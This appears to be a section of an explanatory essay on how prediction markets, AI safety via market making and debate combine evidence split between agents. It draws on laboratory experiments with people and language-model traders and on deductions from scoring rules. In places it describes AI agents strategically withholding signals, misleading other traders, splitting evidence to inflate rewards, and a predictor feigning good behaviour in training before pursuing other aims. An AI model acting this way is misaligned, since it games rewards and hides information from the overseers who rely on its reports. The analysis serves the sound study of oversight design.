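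Waiting until the end also leaves fewer forecasts in which agents can learn from one another. In the earlier example where one agent knows an instrument's reading and the other its offset, honest agents need up to ten forecasts to find the answer. If they saved their information for their last turns, they would have only two. A deadline doesn't help with fair bits, because an honest last forecast is still 1/2.

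An overseer might discourage waiting by shrinking payments over time. Chen and colleagues analyse such a market, in which two traders with independent signals take turns. They prove that in every equilibrium the price approaches the pooled estimate exponentially fast, at a rate that depends on how complementary the signals are. They measure complementarity by dividing the sum of what each trader could earn by trading alone by what the two could earn together. The proof requires this ratio to be above zero, which excludes two fair bits.

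For bits that are 1 with probability 0.51, the ratio is about 0.0006. If payments fall by 10% after each pair of trades, the upper bound on the remaining error takes at least 340,000 trades to halve. Actual traders might converge much faster, but modest discounts do little to remove the temptation to wait. If A expects B to trade honestly on the next turn, A would prefer to go first only if the discount cut A's later payment by more than 99.96%.

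### Would AI agents wait?

Each trader in these models maximises its own total profit. Whether AI agents do the same depends on how their developers train them. The payments below follow from the scoring rule, but the conclusions about how AI agents would behave are inferences that none of these papers tested.

Suppose two agents each receive the sum of both their profits. Payments between them cancel out, so neither has a reason to care which of them moves the price. They could solve the problem even with fair bits. A could forecast 0.6 if its bit is 1 and 0.4 if it is 0, at an expected loss of 0.01, and B would earn that 0.01 back when it moved the price to the answer. They would need to agree on this code in advance. An agent that received only its own profit would have no reason to accept the loss.

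Common ownership alone does not produce this cooperation. If a company runs both agents but rewards each for its own profit, they have the same incentives as competitors. Rewarding agents for earning more than one another would probably give them even less reason to reveal a signal, since doing so would also help a rival.

Copies of one model might predict each other's strategies more easily. This would make bluffing harder, but it wouldn't remove the advantage of silence, and the copies might all decide to wait. But a copy might instead reason that the other will make the same decision it does. If the turn order is random, it would expect an average profit of about 0.125 if both reveal and nothing if both stay silent, so it would reveal. Whether models would reason this way is much less certain than the arithmetic.

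Rewarding each step separately should weaken the incentive to wait, since a perfectly myopic agent revises the price honestly. But training may not produce such an agent when the rewards are small. In the biased two-bit market, an honest first trade wins or loses about 0.01 and gains only 0.0001 on average. It would take about 40,000 trades for the average gain to reach twice its standard error, so training might not distinguish trading honestly from doing nothing. Rewarding the agent for its profit over the whole market would favour waiting, since it would earn about 2,500 times as much by letting the other agent trade first.

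## What happens when people and language models trade on dispersed signals?

Real traders may fail to work out what a price reveals, or trade in ways their own signals don't justify. Experimenters can measure how much this matters in a laboratory market, because they hand out the signals and so know what the pooled information implies.

### Markets with people

In *Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information in Laboratory Security Markets* (working paper 1983, journal article 1988), Plott and Sunder ran eleven markets with students in the United States and India. A security's payout depended on which of three states, X, Y or Z, was true. If it was X, half the traders learned that it was not Y and the other half learned that it was not Z, so their combined information identified the state.

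Prices came to reflect the pooled information when traders could buy a separate security for each state, or when a single security paid every trader the same. They did not when a single security paid different traders different amounts.

The two successful designs covered only five markets. Corgnet, Deck and colleagues (2019), in *Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information*, repeated them with 144 students and four times as much data, and could not reproduce the success. One of the securities was worth 230 in state X to the traders who valued it most. By the third time that state came up, the original traders priced it at 215 on average, but the new traders priced it at 98. Across all the repeated markets, prices were closer to those expected if traders used only their own clues than to those expected if they pooled them.

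The kind of question can't explain this failure for the single security that paid everyone the same. Suppose it pays 50, 240 or 490. For a value v between 50 and 240, traders who know it won't pay 50 can vote +3 and the others −1. For a value between 240 and 490, traders who know it won't pay 490 can vote −3 and the others +1. The security passes Ostrovsky's test by sums, so ideal traders could have priced it correctly. A later version of the replication, *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?* (2022), found reliable aggregation in markets that had both a security for each state and equal payoffs for everyone, two helpful features that many prediction markets combine.

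In *Security Design and Information Aggregation in Markets*, Chen and Kwasnica compared how markets price a majority security and a parity security. Each market had five people, who each received a clue that was equally likely to be G or B. The majority security paid 150 if at least three clues were G, and the parity security paid 150 if the number of G clues was odd. Each paid 50 otherwise. As in the model of Feigenbaum and colleagues, everyone submitted a bid in each round, and the price was the average bid. Honest, rational traders would price the majority security correctly in the second round but leave the parity security at 100 forever.

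Five groups traded the majority security and six traded the parity security, with eight separate markets per group and up to ten rounds in each.

| | Majority | Parity |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between price and payoff | 41 | 52 |
| Markets within 25 of the payoff in the first round | 15% | 8% |
| Markets within 25 of the payoff in the last round | 43% | 10% |

A price of 100 is always 50 away from the payoff, so the parity markets did no better than if everyone had ignored their clues. The majority markets did better (p = 0.03), but far less well than the theory predicts. Only 13 of the 200 opening bids in those markets were close to what the bidder's clue implied. People also tended to bid low. Chen and Kwasnica suggest this could be due to caution or an attempt to buy cheaply.

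Few people in the parity markets opened with the rational bid of 100 either. Their irrational bids could have revealed their clues if they had bid high with a G and low with a B, but they bid very similar amounts with both. Most people then moved their next bid towards the last price, although that price gave them no information.

### Three language models and three signals

Galanis ran a much larger experiment with language models. Three traders took turns trading in a market on whether a company's profits would exceed a million. The answer depended on three yes-or-no signals about the company's sales in different countries, each equally likely to be yes or no. Every trader learned from the prompt these probabilities, how the signals determined the answer, and which trader knew which signals.

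The markets used the logarithmic scoring rule. Each trader started with £1,000 and could buy or sell shares in either answer, or do nothing. Because language models can make arithmetic mistakes, the prompt listed how far various trades would move the price. A model has no memory between calls, so the prompt also included the history of trades and the trader's own private notes from earlier rounds.

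There were four levels of difficulty. The table gives the prices that honest traders would set if each knew that the others were honest and rational, and the estimate the last trader would make if it learned nothing from the others' trades.

| Level | Each trader knows | The answer is yes if | Actual signals | Ideal prices | Last trader's estimate alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | its own signal | at least two are yes | yes, yes, yes | 0.75, 1, 1 | 0.75 |
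| Medium | its own signal | all three are yes | yes, yes, no | 0.25, 0.5, 0 | 0 |
| Hard | its own signal | all three are yes | yes, yes, yes | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 0.25 |
| Very Hard | the other two signals | exactly two are yes | yes, yes, yes | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |

In the Medium markets, the last trader's signal is a no, which settles the question, so the trader can set the right price without learning anything from the others. The question is the same in the Hard markets, but the last trader has to infer from the price that the other two signals are both yes.

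Galanis also varied four other conditions:

- the number of rounds (3, 6 or 9, so that each trader had one, two or three turns)
- the opening price (0.3, 0.5 or 0.7)
- whether traders could post public comments
- whether the prompt asked them to maximise their profit in the current round or over all rounds

With the four levels of difficulty, this makes 144 combinations. In January 2026, twelve teams traded in every combination at least once, for a total of 1,772 markets. The models were Claude Haiku 3.5 and 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-5 mini, and two small open models, gemma3:4b and qwen3:8b. The same teams then traded in 1,728 more markets after reading a summary of the first results. In April 2026, four teams of stronger models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) traded in 576 markets, which brought the total to 4,076.

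Eight of the January teams each consisted of three copies of one model. The other four mixed different models, as did one of the April teams. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) treats copies of one model, when given different contexts, as agents with a common prior.

### A price that doesn't move

The Very Hard markets are a version of the puzzle in which three girls can see one another's hats but not their own. Suppose the signals are numbered 1, 2 and 3, and each trader sees every signal except the one with its own number. All three signals are yes, so the answer is no.

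Trader 1 sees that signals 2 and 3 are both yes. The answer is no if signal 1 is also yes, and yes if signal 1 is no, so trader 1 sets the price at 0.5. It would have set a price of 0 if signals 2 and 3 had both been no, since at most one signal could then have been yes. Everyone can therefore infer from the price of 0.5 that at least one of signals 2 and 3 is yes.

Trader 2 sees signals 1 and 3. If signal 3 were no, trader 2 could infer from the first trade that signal 2 was yes. It would then know all three signals and move the price to 0 or 1. But signal 3 is yes, so trader 2 can't tell whether signal 2 is yes or no, and it leaves the price at 0.5.

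Trader 3 sees that signals 1 and 2 are yes. Because trader 2 did not change the price, trader 3 can infer that signal 3 is yes too, and it moves the price to 0.

So trader 3 has to consider what trader 2 would have concluded from trader 1's trade if signal 3 had been different. The clue is that the price stayed the same, which could easily look as if trader 2 had nothing to add. Galanis reports that all the models could describe the hat puzzle fairly accurately when asked about it separately, but none appeared to recognise it while trading.

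### Results from January 2026

In the median Easy or Medium market, the final price gave the correct answer a probability of nearly 1. That probability fell to about 0.73 in the median Hard market and 0.5 in the median Very Hard one. The last trader in a Very Hard market would also set a price of 0.5 if it had learned nothing from the others.

Galanis compares this with experiments in which people rarely manage more than two steps of reasoning about one another. In one of them, Kneeland (2015) estimated that 93% of subjects were rational, but only 44% reasoned to the third order and 22% to the fourth. The comparison is suggestive, but no people traded in these markets.

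The medians don't show some large errors. In 15% of the Medium markets, the final price put the probability of a yes above 0.9, although the last trader's own signal ruled out a yes. Those errors can't be explained by a failure to work out what other traders know. The traders also lost £46 each on average, when they could have broken even by never trading. Ideal traders would have made £25 each.

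The log of one Easy market shows how a price can be right for poor reasons. The first trader saw a yes signal and correctly put the probability of a yes at 0.75. It then bought enough shares to push the price to about 0.995, and wrote in its private notes that this price was still below its estimate. The other two signals were also yes, so the price was nearly right. But the trader didn't know that, and it would have pushed the price just as high if both had been no.

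Teams with higher scores on a general index of model ability made smaller errors on average, mainly because fewer of their markets ended at the wrong extreme, but the error in their median market was no smaller.

Letting traders post comments, adding rounds and asking traders to plan ahead had no significant effect on accuracy. The experiment could have detected quite modest effects of some of these changes. For example, if asking traders to plan ahead had raised the median probability of the correct answer in the Very Hard markets from 0.5 to about 0.72, the analysis would probably have detected the effect. The estimates for the Hard markets were too imprecise to be informative.

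The theory predicts that such changes make no difference because rational traders would reach the right price anyway, and Galanis treats these null results as consistent with it. But these traders often didn't reach the right price, so the comments could have helped a great deal. In a Very Hard market, any trader who truthfully posted both of its signals would have told the other two everything they needed to know.

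The opening price made little difference on average. But in the Very Hard markets, the worst results were worse with an opening price of 0.3 than with the other two, even though 0.3 was the closest to the correct price of 0.

The teams that read a summary of the first results did no better. The summary covered which levels were hardest and which conditions had made no difference, but not how to infer another trader's signal from a price.

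### Stronger models in April 2026

Galanis counts a market as having aggregated its information if the final price is within 0.1 of the correct price. The table compares the April teams with all the January teams and with the four January teams that scored highest on the ability index.

| Level | January, all teams | January, top four teams | April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 68.5% | 66.0% | 80.6% |
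| Medium | 69.3% | 86.8% | 100% |
| Hard | 44.0% | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Very Hard | 18.7% | 22.2% | 16.7% |

The stronger models did better at the first three levels. The largest gain was in the Medium markets, where the last trader didn't need to learn anything from the others. In the Very Hard markets, they aggregated information no more often than the earlier models, but their failures were different:

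| Final price in Very Hard markets | January, all teams | January, top four teams | April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 0.1 of the correct price | 18.7% | 22.2% | 16.7% |
| Within 0.1 of 0.5 | 37.6% | 56.2% | 66.0% |
| More than 0.9 from the correct price | 30.3% | 9.0% | 10.4% |
| Anything else | 13.4% | 12.5% | 6.9% |

The April figures come from 144 markets and only four teams, so the fall from 18.7% to 16.7% could easily be chance. A small improvement could also have gone unnoticed, though a large one is much less likely to have been missed.

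The change in how these markets failed matters to anyone reading the prices. In January, Very Hard markets that ended near 0 or 1 were right only 38% of the time. In April, they were right 62% of the time, and when a market didn't end near 0 or 1, readers could usually tell from the price that it hadn't found the answer.

The Hard markets did less well. In April, about half of them reached the right price, but another 18.8% ended at the wrong extreme. Their mean squared error was between 0.26 and 0.31, depending on the number of rounds. A price that always stayed at 0.5 would have had an error of 0.25, so by that measure an overseer would have done slightly better to ignore the market.

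A final price near 0.5 doesn't prove that the last trader failed to follow the reasoning. Trader 3 can rely on the unchanged price only if it believes that trader 2 would have moved it had signal 3 been no. If it thinks there is a chance q that trader 2 would have worked this out, and that otherwise trader 2 would have left the price at 0.5, then it should put the probability of a yes at

(1 − q) / (2 − q)

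This is 0 when q is 1 and 1/2 when q is 0. It stays above 0.4 as long as q is below 1/3, so a trader who doubts the others enough would be right to leave the price near 0.5. Given how these models traded, such doubts might have been reasonable. Ostrovsky's theorem excludes them because, in equilibrium, every trader knows the others' strategies.

The experiment can't distinguish poor reasoning from justified doubt about others' reasoning. One way to test this would be to tell a model that the other traders are programs that always set the ideal price. If the model then found the right answer, its earlier failure would have come from doubt about the other traders.

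Each level also used only one combination of signals, so the correct answer was yes in every Easy and Hard market and no in every Medium and Very Hard one. A tendency to favour one answer would affect the comparison between levels. In January, the weaker teams' prices drifted towards 0.75 in both the Hard and the Very Hard markets, although the correct prices were 1 and 0 respectively. These teams may have come closer to the correct price in the Hard markets only because they tended to buy yes.

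All these results are for models available by April 2026. The gains at the three easier levels came within about three months, so the figures may not apply to later models.

### What the traders wrote

In half the markets, traders could post a public comment with each trade, in addition to a private note. The private notes averaged 83.5 words and the public comments 40. In the Easy market described above, the first trader wrote in its private note that its signal was yes, but told the others only that "my analysis" suggested a high probability of success.

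Galanis used Gemini 3 Flash, which was also one of the trading models, to judge whether each comment in the two January waves revealed the trader's signal, withheld it or lied about it. Traders were more guarded at the three harder levels than in the Easy markets, and more guarded after reading in the summary of earlier results that comments didn't improve accuracy. Asking them to plan ahead made no significant difference.

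The theory of complementary signals gives traders a reason to hold back until their last turn. Traders' comments did reveal more in rounds 3, 6 and 9, the possible final rounds, but this happened even when traders knew the market would continue. In nine-round markets, the odds of a more guarded comment were about 46% lower in round 6 than in round 1, although the trader in round 6 had another turn in round 9.

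The first two traders also did not become significantly more open on their last turns in nine-round markets, when revealing a signal could no longer hurt them. Galanis concludes that the models were responding to the number of the round and not planning ahead. The third trader always had rounds 3, 6 and 9, so going last might have had its own effect, but that wouldn't explain why the other two stayed guarded.

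An overseer may find this kind of secrecy harder to remove than strategic secrecy, which should end on a trader's last turn. In the three-round markets, each trader had only one turn, so no comment could reduce its later profits. Yet the first trader was still more guarded than the third. But revealing a signal also brought no reward, and the traders' only instruction was to maximise their own payoff. A different instruction, or a payment for useful comments, might have changed what they wrote.

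### What these failures say about XOR

All four of Galanis's securities are separable, so ideal traders would eventually price them correctly from any prior, and would need only three trades if they were honest. The failures therefore show that these models fell short of the ideal under these prompts, and better reasoning or more trust in one another could in principle fix that. These markets don't test what happens when honest prices carry no information, as with the XOR of fair bits. Chen and Kwasnica's parity markets do, but with people.

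A small change to the Very Hard markets would test it with language models. The traders would see the same signals but trade on whether an odd number of those signals were yes. That question is not separable, and if each signal were equally likely to be yes or no, honest traders would keep the price at 0.5.

The final price might then look much as it did in two thirds of the April markets. However, better reasoning about prices would no longer help, though truthful comments still could.

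## Can market making surface evidence that counts only in combination?

Traders in those language-model markets were not rewarded for truthful comments, whereas market making rewards an AI system directly for its messages. Whether this reward brings out evidence that matters only in combination depends on how much one message can hold, who knows what, and when the exchange stops.

### The procedure

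For a yes-or-no question, the training procedure in *AI safety via market making* runs as follows:

1. The predictor states a probability p₁, its forecast of the judge's final belief that the answer is yes.
2. The adversary sees p₁ and writes a message meant to change the prediction as much as possible.
3. The predictor reads the message and makes a new prediction, p₂. The two models continue in this way until the predictions stop changing or they reach a set number of rounds.
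4. The judge reads all the messages and gives a final probability, p*.

At each step t, the predictor's loss is

−p* log pₜ − (1 − p*) log(1 − pₜ)

which is lowest when pₜ equals p*. A predictor that can't tell where the judge will end up does best to predict the average of the possibilities. Since even the first prediction has to match the judge's final belief, the predictor learns to anticipate the whole exchange. After training, the developers discard the adversary, and the predictor answers new questions on its own.

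The adversary's reward for a message is the change that follows it:

|pₜ₊₁ − pₜ|

For the last message, p* replaces the next prediction. With open-ended questions, the predictor assigns a probability to every answer the judge might write, and the adversary earns the Kullback–Leibler divergence between one prediction and the next. In both versions, the adversary earns nothing for a message that leaves the prediction unchanged.

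Hubinger derives this reward from a trader who can influence the event it bets on. Suppose a contract that pays $1 costs 50 cents, and a trader with $10 knows how to raise the probability of the event to 0.9. The trader buys 20 contracts, acts, and expects to receive $18. In general, a trader with budget B who can change the probability from p to q expects

B × max(q/p, (1 − q)/(1 − p))

This grows as q moves away from p in either direction, so if the price is stable, no action open to the trader would change the probability much. In market making, the event is the judge's final answer and the actions are arguments. Hubinger therefore hopes that a stable prediction will match what the judge would believe after hearing every potentially convincing argument, whereas debate presents only the best arguments for two positions.

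Both models have to be myopic. A predictor that planned ahead might behave well during training to get deployed, and then pursue other aims. An adversary that planned ahead might release its information slowly to collect more reward. Hubinger proposes that the judge, with the predictor's help, estimate the probability that each model is planning ahead and add that estimate to the model's loss. Single-step myopia should be easier to check than myopia over a whole training episode, because the judge only has to detect whether a model plans ahead, not how far ahead.

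### Two bits, one or two adversaries

Suppose the question is whether two fair bits differ. The judge can verify any bit she sees and reasons correctly from it. Hubinger's post doesn't discuss this kind of evidence, so the conclusions below are deductions from the loss functions, not experimental results. In the first three cases, the predictor has not seen the bits.

Market making surfaces the evidence if one adversary holds both bits and can put them in one message. The judge moves to 0 or 1, the prediction moves with her, and the adversary earns 1/2. Showing one bit would earn nothing, so even a myopic adversary prefers to show both. It therefore has a reason to search for the right pair, though it may have trouble finding it, since 1,000 facts make 499,500 pairs.

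Suppose each message can hold only one bit. After the first bit, the judge is still at 1/2. The predictor also stays at 1/2, even if it predicts that the second bit will follow, because that bit is equally likely to move her either way. The adversary earns nothing for the first bit, just as it would for an irrelevant remark, so training doesn't favor the bit over the remark. And because the prediction hasn't changed, the procedure may stop before the second message, which would have earned 1/2.

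Longer messages don't help if two adversaries hold one bit each. Whichever goes first earns nothing, and the other earns 1/2. If they cared about their total reward, each would want the other to go first, as traders with complementary signals do.

| Who holds the bits | What one message can hold | Reward for the first message | Reward for the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adversary | both bits | 1/2 | 0 |
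| One adversary | one bit | 0 | 1/2, if the procedure continues |
| Two adversaries | the sender's bit | 0 | 1/2, if the procedure continues |

A small bias helps more here than it did in the markets. If each bit is 1 with probability 0.51, revealing the first bit earns about 0.01 and revealing the second earns about 0.5. The second therefore earns about 50 times as much as the first, compared with 2,500 times as much under the quadratic scoring rule, which squares the change.

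If only the adversary has read a file, the predictor can't report the file's contents once the developers discard the adversary, even if the file would count as evidence on its own. An overseer who wanted to collect private signals through market making would have to keep the adversaries running.

### When only the judge is missing the bits

The outcome can be better if the predictor can also see both bits. Suppose the answer is yes and the predictor expects the second bit to follow the first. It then raises its prediction as soon as the first bit appears, so revealing the first bit earns a reward.

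However, the prediction can't settle at exactly 1 before the judge has seen both bits, because the adversary could then earn 1/2 by withholding the missing bit and leaving the judge at 1/2. With one bit missing and one message left, the only stable prediction is 3/4. The adversary then earns 1/4 whether or not it shows the bit, and it shows the bit half the time.

We can work backwards from there. If the answer depends on j bits and there are exactly m messages, each with room for one bit, the opening prediction when the answer is yes is

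1/2 + 1/2 × (probability of at least j heads in m fair coin flips)

For the parity of two bits, this is 0.625 with two messages and about 0.995 with ten. For the parity of ten bits, it is only 0.5005 with ten messages. So having many more messages than bits nearly removes the problem when both models know everything and only the judge does not.

This calculation assumes a fixed number of rounds. Suppose instead that the procedure stops as soon as two predictions in a row are the same. A predictor that predicts 1/2 both at the start and after one bit will then always be right, because the procedure stops after the adversary shows one bit, when the judge has seen too little to move from 1/2. Neither model has an incentive to change. In the discussion under the post, Hubinger says he intends the procedure to stop at convergence.

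One commenter there asked what would happen if a question took far longer to settle than any question in training. The commenter's example was asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy is a good idea. Stopping after a fixed number of rounds might give an essentially random answer. Hubinger replied that the predictor's behaviour on such a question would depend on facts about neural networks that nobody yet knows.

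### Should the adversary look ahead?

A far-sighted adversary with both bits would supply the first for nothing in order to earn 1/2 for the second. Katja Grace's *How to buy a truth from a liar*, a forerunner of the proposal, relies on this kind of planning. Grace imagines hiring an expert whose evidence you can verify but whom you don't trust to show you all of it, and paying the expert each time you change your mind. She argues that the expert's most profitable strategy must leave you with the correct conclusion, because otherwise the expert could earn one more payment by handing over the remaining evidence.

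That argument covers paired evidence as long as one expert has the whole pair. If two experts each have half, neither can reveal all the remaining evidence. You could then be left with the wrong conclusion, even though neither expert can earn another payment alone.

Hubinger reports that Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who proposed debate, rejected Grace's scheme because an expert who plans ahead could split the information into arbitrarily small pieces. Market making can create a large incentive to do the same. Suppose an adversary can prove the answer to a question that opens at 1/2. If it gives the proof in one message, it earns 1/2. It could instead release noisy hints that each move the prediction up or down by 0.1, in a direction that even an accurate predictor can't foresee. On average, the prediction would then take 25 messages to reach 0 or 1, and the adversary would earn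 2.5. With steps of 0.01, the adversary would send 2,500 messages on average and earn 25.

A myopic adversary has no reason to send the first of two pieces of evidence that count only together, while a far-sighted one has reason to spread its evidence over as many messages as possible.

Part of this dilemma comes from rewarding the absolute size of each change. If the adversary earned the square of the change instead, it would average 0.25 in total whether it sent one message, 25 or 2,500. It would gain nothing by delaying, and it would still have a reason to supply the first bit. But this would give up the single-step myopia that Hubinger considers one of the proposal's main advantages, and two far-sighted adversaries with one bit each would still wait for each other.

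Another part of the proposal might help when two adversaries each hold one bit. Hubinger suggests attaching to each message a copy of the adversary that wrote it, so that later adversaries can question or inspect the copy to catch lies. An adversary that exposes an earlier lie earns a reward for moving the prediction back. An adversary holding one bit could also question the other's copy, learn the second bit, and state both in one message. Even a myopic adversary would have a reason to do this, but it would need to know what to ask, and the copy would have to answer truthfully or be transparent enough for the adversary to read the bit directly.

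### Adding up a long list

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised two objections in the comments on the post. The first was that market making uses the judge's time poorly. At best, the predictor learns what the judge would think after reading a limited number of arguments. In debate, the judge only has to decide which of two arguments is better, so a short transcript can represent a much larger tree of possible arguments.

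In Shah's example, a judge must sum a list of numbers but can add only two at a time. In a debate, one side claims a total and a sum for each half of the list, and the other side picks the half it disputes. Repeating this ten times narrows a list of 1,024 numbers to a single number that the judge can check. In market making, the judge has no reason to trust an adversary's claim about half the list, so she would need about 1,000 additions.

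Shah compared market making and debate using complexity classes, which group problems by the resources needed to solve them. Market making would reach NP, the problems for which a yes answer has a short proof that a judge can check quickly. Debate would reach PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it needs an enormous amount of time. Researchers believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

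Hubinger replied that arguments could cite the predictor's own answers to other questions. The judge would listen to only two kinds of argument:

- The sum of a list with one number is that number.
- The sum of a longer list is z, because the predictor's most likely answers for its two halves are x and y, and x + y = z.

If the predictor is wrong about a single number, the adversary can earn a reward by showing that number. Once the predictor is right about single numbers, the adversary can change its answer for a pair only by showing the correct sum, and the same applies to longer lists, up to the full one. The predictor therefore ends up giving the right total immediately, although the judge never does more than one addition.

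In *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020), Hubinger lists what each method can reach by proofs of this kind:

| Method | Problems it can solve |
|---|---|
| Debate | PSPACE |
| Market making | EXP: solvable in exponential time |
| Debate with cross-examination | NEXP: solutions can be checked in exponential time |
| Market making with pointers | R: everything a computer can decide in finite time |

Pointers let the judge refer to texts too long for her to read in full. For every problem in the class, the judge has a quick strategy that makes a perfectly trained predictor give the right answer. These results don't involve split knowledge, because everyone has access to the problem. They show how far a judge might rely on models that can compute more than she can.

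Hubinger's induction also works for parity. The parity of a list follows from the parities of its two halves, so a predictor that can see every bit can learn the answer. The induction might also help two adversaries who each hold one bit, if the developers asked "What is A's bit?" and "What is B's bit?" as separate questions. Each adversary would earn 1/2 for answering about its own bit, and if the predictor kept both answers, an argument about parity could cite them. Someone would have to know which questions to ask, as with the second contract that Chen and colleagues suggested for their election example. Recursive information markets develop the idea further.

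### Circular support

Shah objected that the judge would rely on answers she can't check. Early in training, many of the predictor's answers will be wrong. If the adversary cited a wrong answer and the judge accepted it, her mistaken verdict would then train the predictor.

For sums, the judge can prevent this by insisting that every claim rest on shorter lists. In general, it may not be clear which of two questions is simpler. In Shah's example, the adversary supports "8 − 5 = 2" by citing the predictor's answer that 2 + 5 = 8, and supports "2 + 5 = 8" by citing its answer that 8 − 5 = 2. These equations stand in for ones so long that the judge can check only the step between them.

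Parity has cycles of the same kind. Suppose coins 1 to 4 show an even number of heads, and coin 5 is heads. If the predictor wrongly says that the number of heads is odd for the first four coins and even for all five, an adversary can use either answer, together with coin 5, to support the other. Each step is valid, so the judge would find the mistake only by working up from single coins.

Hubinger answered that a judge could in theory always insist on simpler questions. Shah doubted that people could do so in practice, but thought the problem might not matter, since there are many ways to argue for a true answer and they are unlikely to all fail in the same way. Both wanted to see experiments.

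Another commenter pointed out that a long chain of cited answers is likely to contain a mistake somewhere. Such a mistake is especially damaging for parity. Suppose the predictor has an independent 1% chance of misreading each of 100 coins. Its count of heads will typically be off by about one, but the parity it computes will be right only 57% of the time.

### Counting coins and finding their parity

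Shah's second objection was that the procedure might never settle on the truth. Suppose 100 numbers add up to about 1,000. An adversary could falsely claim to have picked two at random, show that they are 20 and 30, and conclude that the total is about 2,500. If this changes the judge's estimate at all, the adversary earns a reward. Hubinger replied that in the long run the adversary wouldn't gain from such an argument if another argument could change the judge's mind back. Shah answered that this holds only if all the necessary arguments fit in the transcript.

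To show this, Shah considers N coins that the predictor and the adversary can both see. The judge wants to know how many are heads, but she sees only the coins the adversary shows her, one per message. There are far more coins than messages. She estimates the total by adding half the number of unseen coins to the heads she has seen. If the adversary shows coins at random, each one changes her answer by 0.5 and the prediction by nearly as much. The adversary keeps earning about 0.5 per message, which is more than it would get if the predictor always gave the true count.

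Hubinger replied that such an adversary isn't myopic in the intended sense. It benefits from being unpredictable only because its general behaviour influences what the predictor has learned to expect, and a properly myopic adversary would take the predictor as given. Hubinger suggested training methods that don't reward this foresight and checks on the model's reasoning, but said it was unknown whether they would work.

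Even an adversary that takes the predictor as given can keep the prediction away from the truth when the transcript is too short. Suppose three of four coins are heads, and the adversary can show the judge only one. The judge will estimate 2.5 heads if she sees heads and 1.5 if she sees tails. The adversary does best to show tails if the prediction is 2.5 and heads if it is 1.5. The only stable prediction is 2, one below the true count, with the adversary showing heads half the time and tails half the time.

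Suppose the judge wants to know whether the number of heads is odd, and she treats each unseen coin as fair. Her estimate stays at 1/2 until she has seen every coin. If there are more coins than messages, the adversary can't change her estimate, so the predictor is right to say 1/2 throughout.

| | How many heads? | Is the number of heads odd? |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's starting answer | N/2 | 1/2 |
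| Effect of one more coin | moves her by 0.5 | none until the last coin |
| Adversary's reward per message | about 0.5 | 0 |
| Does the prediction settle? | no | yes, immediately, at 1/2 |

In the counting version, an overseer can see that the predictions are still moving, but in the parity version they are stable from the start. Stability is supposed to mean that no remaining argument would change the judge's mind. Hubinger's market analogy supports the weaker conclusion that no *single* further message would change the prediction much. That is true of every message the adversary can send in the parity version, even though all the coins together would settle the question.

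### Experiments with language models

Experiments so far have tested the exchange of messages but not the training. *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making* (Holmes, 2024) found that openly available language models could play the roles in a small version of market making. The experiment left out the reinforcement learning that is supposed to make models good at those roles.

Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, ran a larger test, also by prompting existing models instead of training them. One copy of a model acted as market maker. It stated a claim, gave its reasoning, and made a prediction between 0 and 1. A second copy acted as trader and wrote one sentence to raise or lower that prediction as much as possible, under an instruction not to make up information. The market maker then judged again, taking the trader's arguments into account.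 The two repeated this until the market maker had given ten judgments or its last three predictions lay within 0.2 of one another.

Gho and colleagues used no separate judge. They measured how the market maker's accuracy changed from its first judgment to its last, on questions with known answers from five datasets. TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions, Scruples contains everyday moral dilemmas, and CommonsenseQA 2.0 tests general knowledge. The other two datasets come from ETHICS, a collection of moral questions. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for five GPT models, seven Qwen3 models and four Llama 3 models.

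| Questions | GPT | Qwen3 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | +2.7 | +6.1 | +5.0 |
| Scruples | +1.2 | +6.1 | +1.1 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | +1.0 | +6.7 | +0.9 |
| ETHICS, commonsense | +1.8 | +6.0 | +0.7 |
| ETHICS, justice | −1.0 | +10.0 | −0.9 |

Results varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. All the Qwen3 models except the smallest improved on every set of questions, by up to 20 points. In the other two families, accuracy rose in 25 of 45 comparisons and fell in 20. The two open-weight GPT models got worse in eight of ten comparisons. Llama's average gain on TruthfulQA came mostly from its largest model, which improved by 17 points. Gho and colleagues suggest that mid-sized models gain the most, because they can follow the arguments but still have room to improve.

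It is hard to tell how much of this improvement came from the trader, because the market maker's last judgment followed several rounds of further reasoning, while the baseline was its first attempt. A fairer comparison would have let the model reconsider its answer the same number of times without a trader. Gho and colleagues also report that market making was up to 8% more accurate than debate, but they give no table of results for that comparison. They note that in some configurations debate improved more over its own baseline than market making did.

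None of the tasks split knowledge between agents. The trader and the market maker used the same model and saw the same question, so the trader could remind the market maker of something it had overlooked but had no private evidence to add. The gains are therefore evidence about whether a model can correct itself when challenged, not about whether market making can combine what different agents know.

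The same set-up could handle one simple kind of split knowledge. The market maker also acts as judge, so it could hold one bit while the trader held the other, and the trader could supply the missing bit in a single sentence. The trader would have a reason to do so even without knowing the answer, because its task is to move the prediction in either direction.

If the trader held all the bits but could put only one in each sentence, the stopping rule could end the exchange before the trader had revealed them all. With two bits, the market maker's judgment would be 0.5 at the start and again after the first bit. The second bit would then move its third judgment to 0 or 1, which would keep the exchange going. With three bits, its first three judgments would all be 0.5, so the exchange would end before the trader could reveal the last bit.

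## What can debate recover when each debater knows only part of the answer?

In market making, the adversary earns a reward for moving the judge in either direction. A debater earns a reward only for moving the judge towards its own side, so it may prefer to withhold evidence that would settle the question.

Suppose debater A argues that two fair bits differ, and debater B argues that they match. Each debater knows only one of the bits and can either prove its value to the judge or stay silent. A speaks first and B replies. Each then receives a payment equal to the probability the judge assigns to its side. The results below are calculated from these rules, not taken from published work.

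If both debaters stay silent, the judge's probability stays at 1/2 and each debater gets 1/2. If A reveals its bit, B knows whether the two bits match. When they match, B reveals its own bit, the judge becomes certain that they match, and A gets nothing. When they differ, B stays silent. If the judge infers nothing from this silence, its probability stays at 1/2 and A gets 1/2. The two cases are equally likely, so A averages 1/4 and B averages 3/4.

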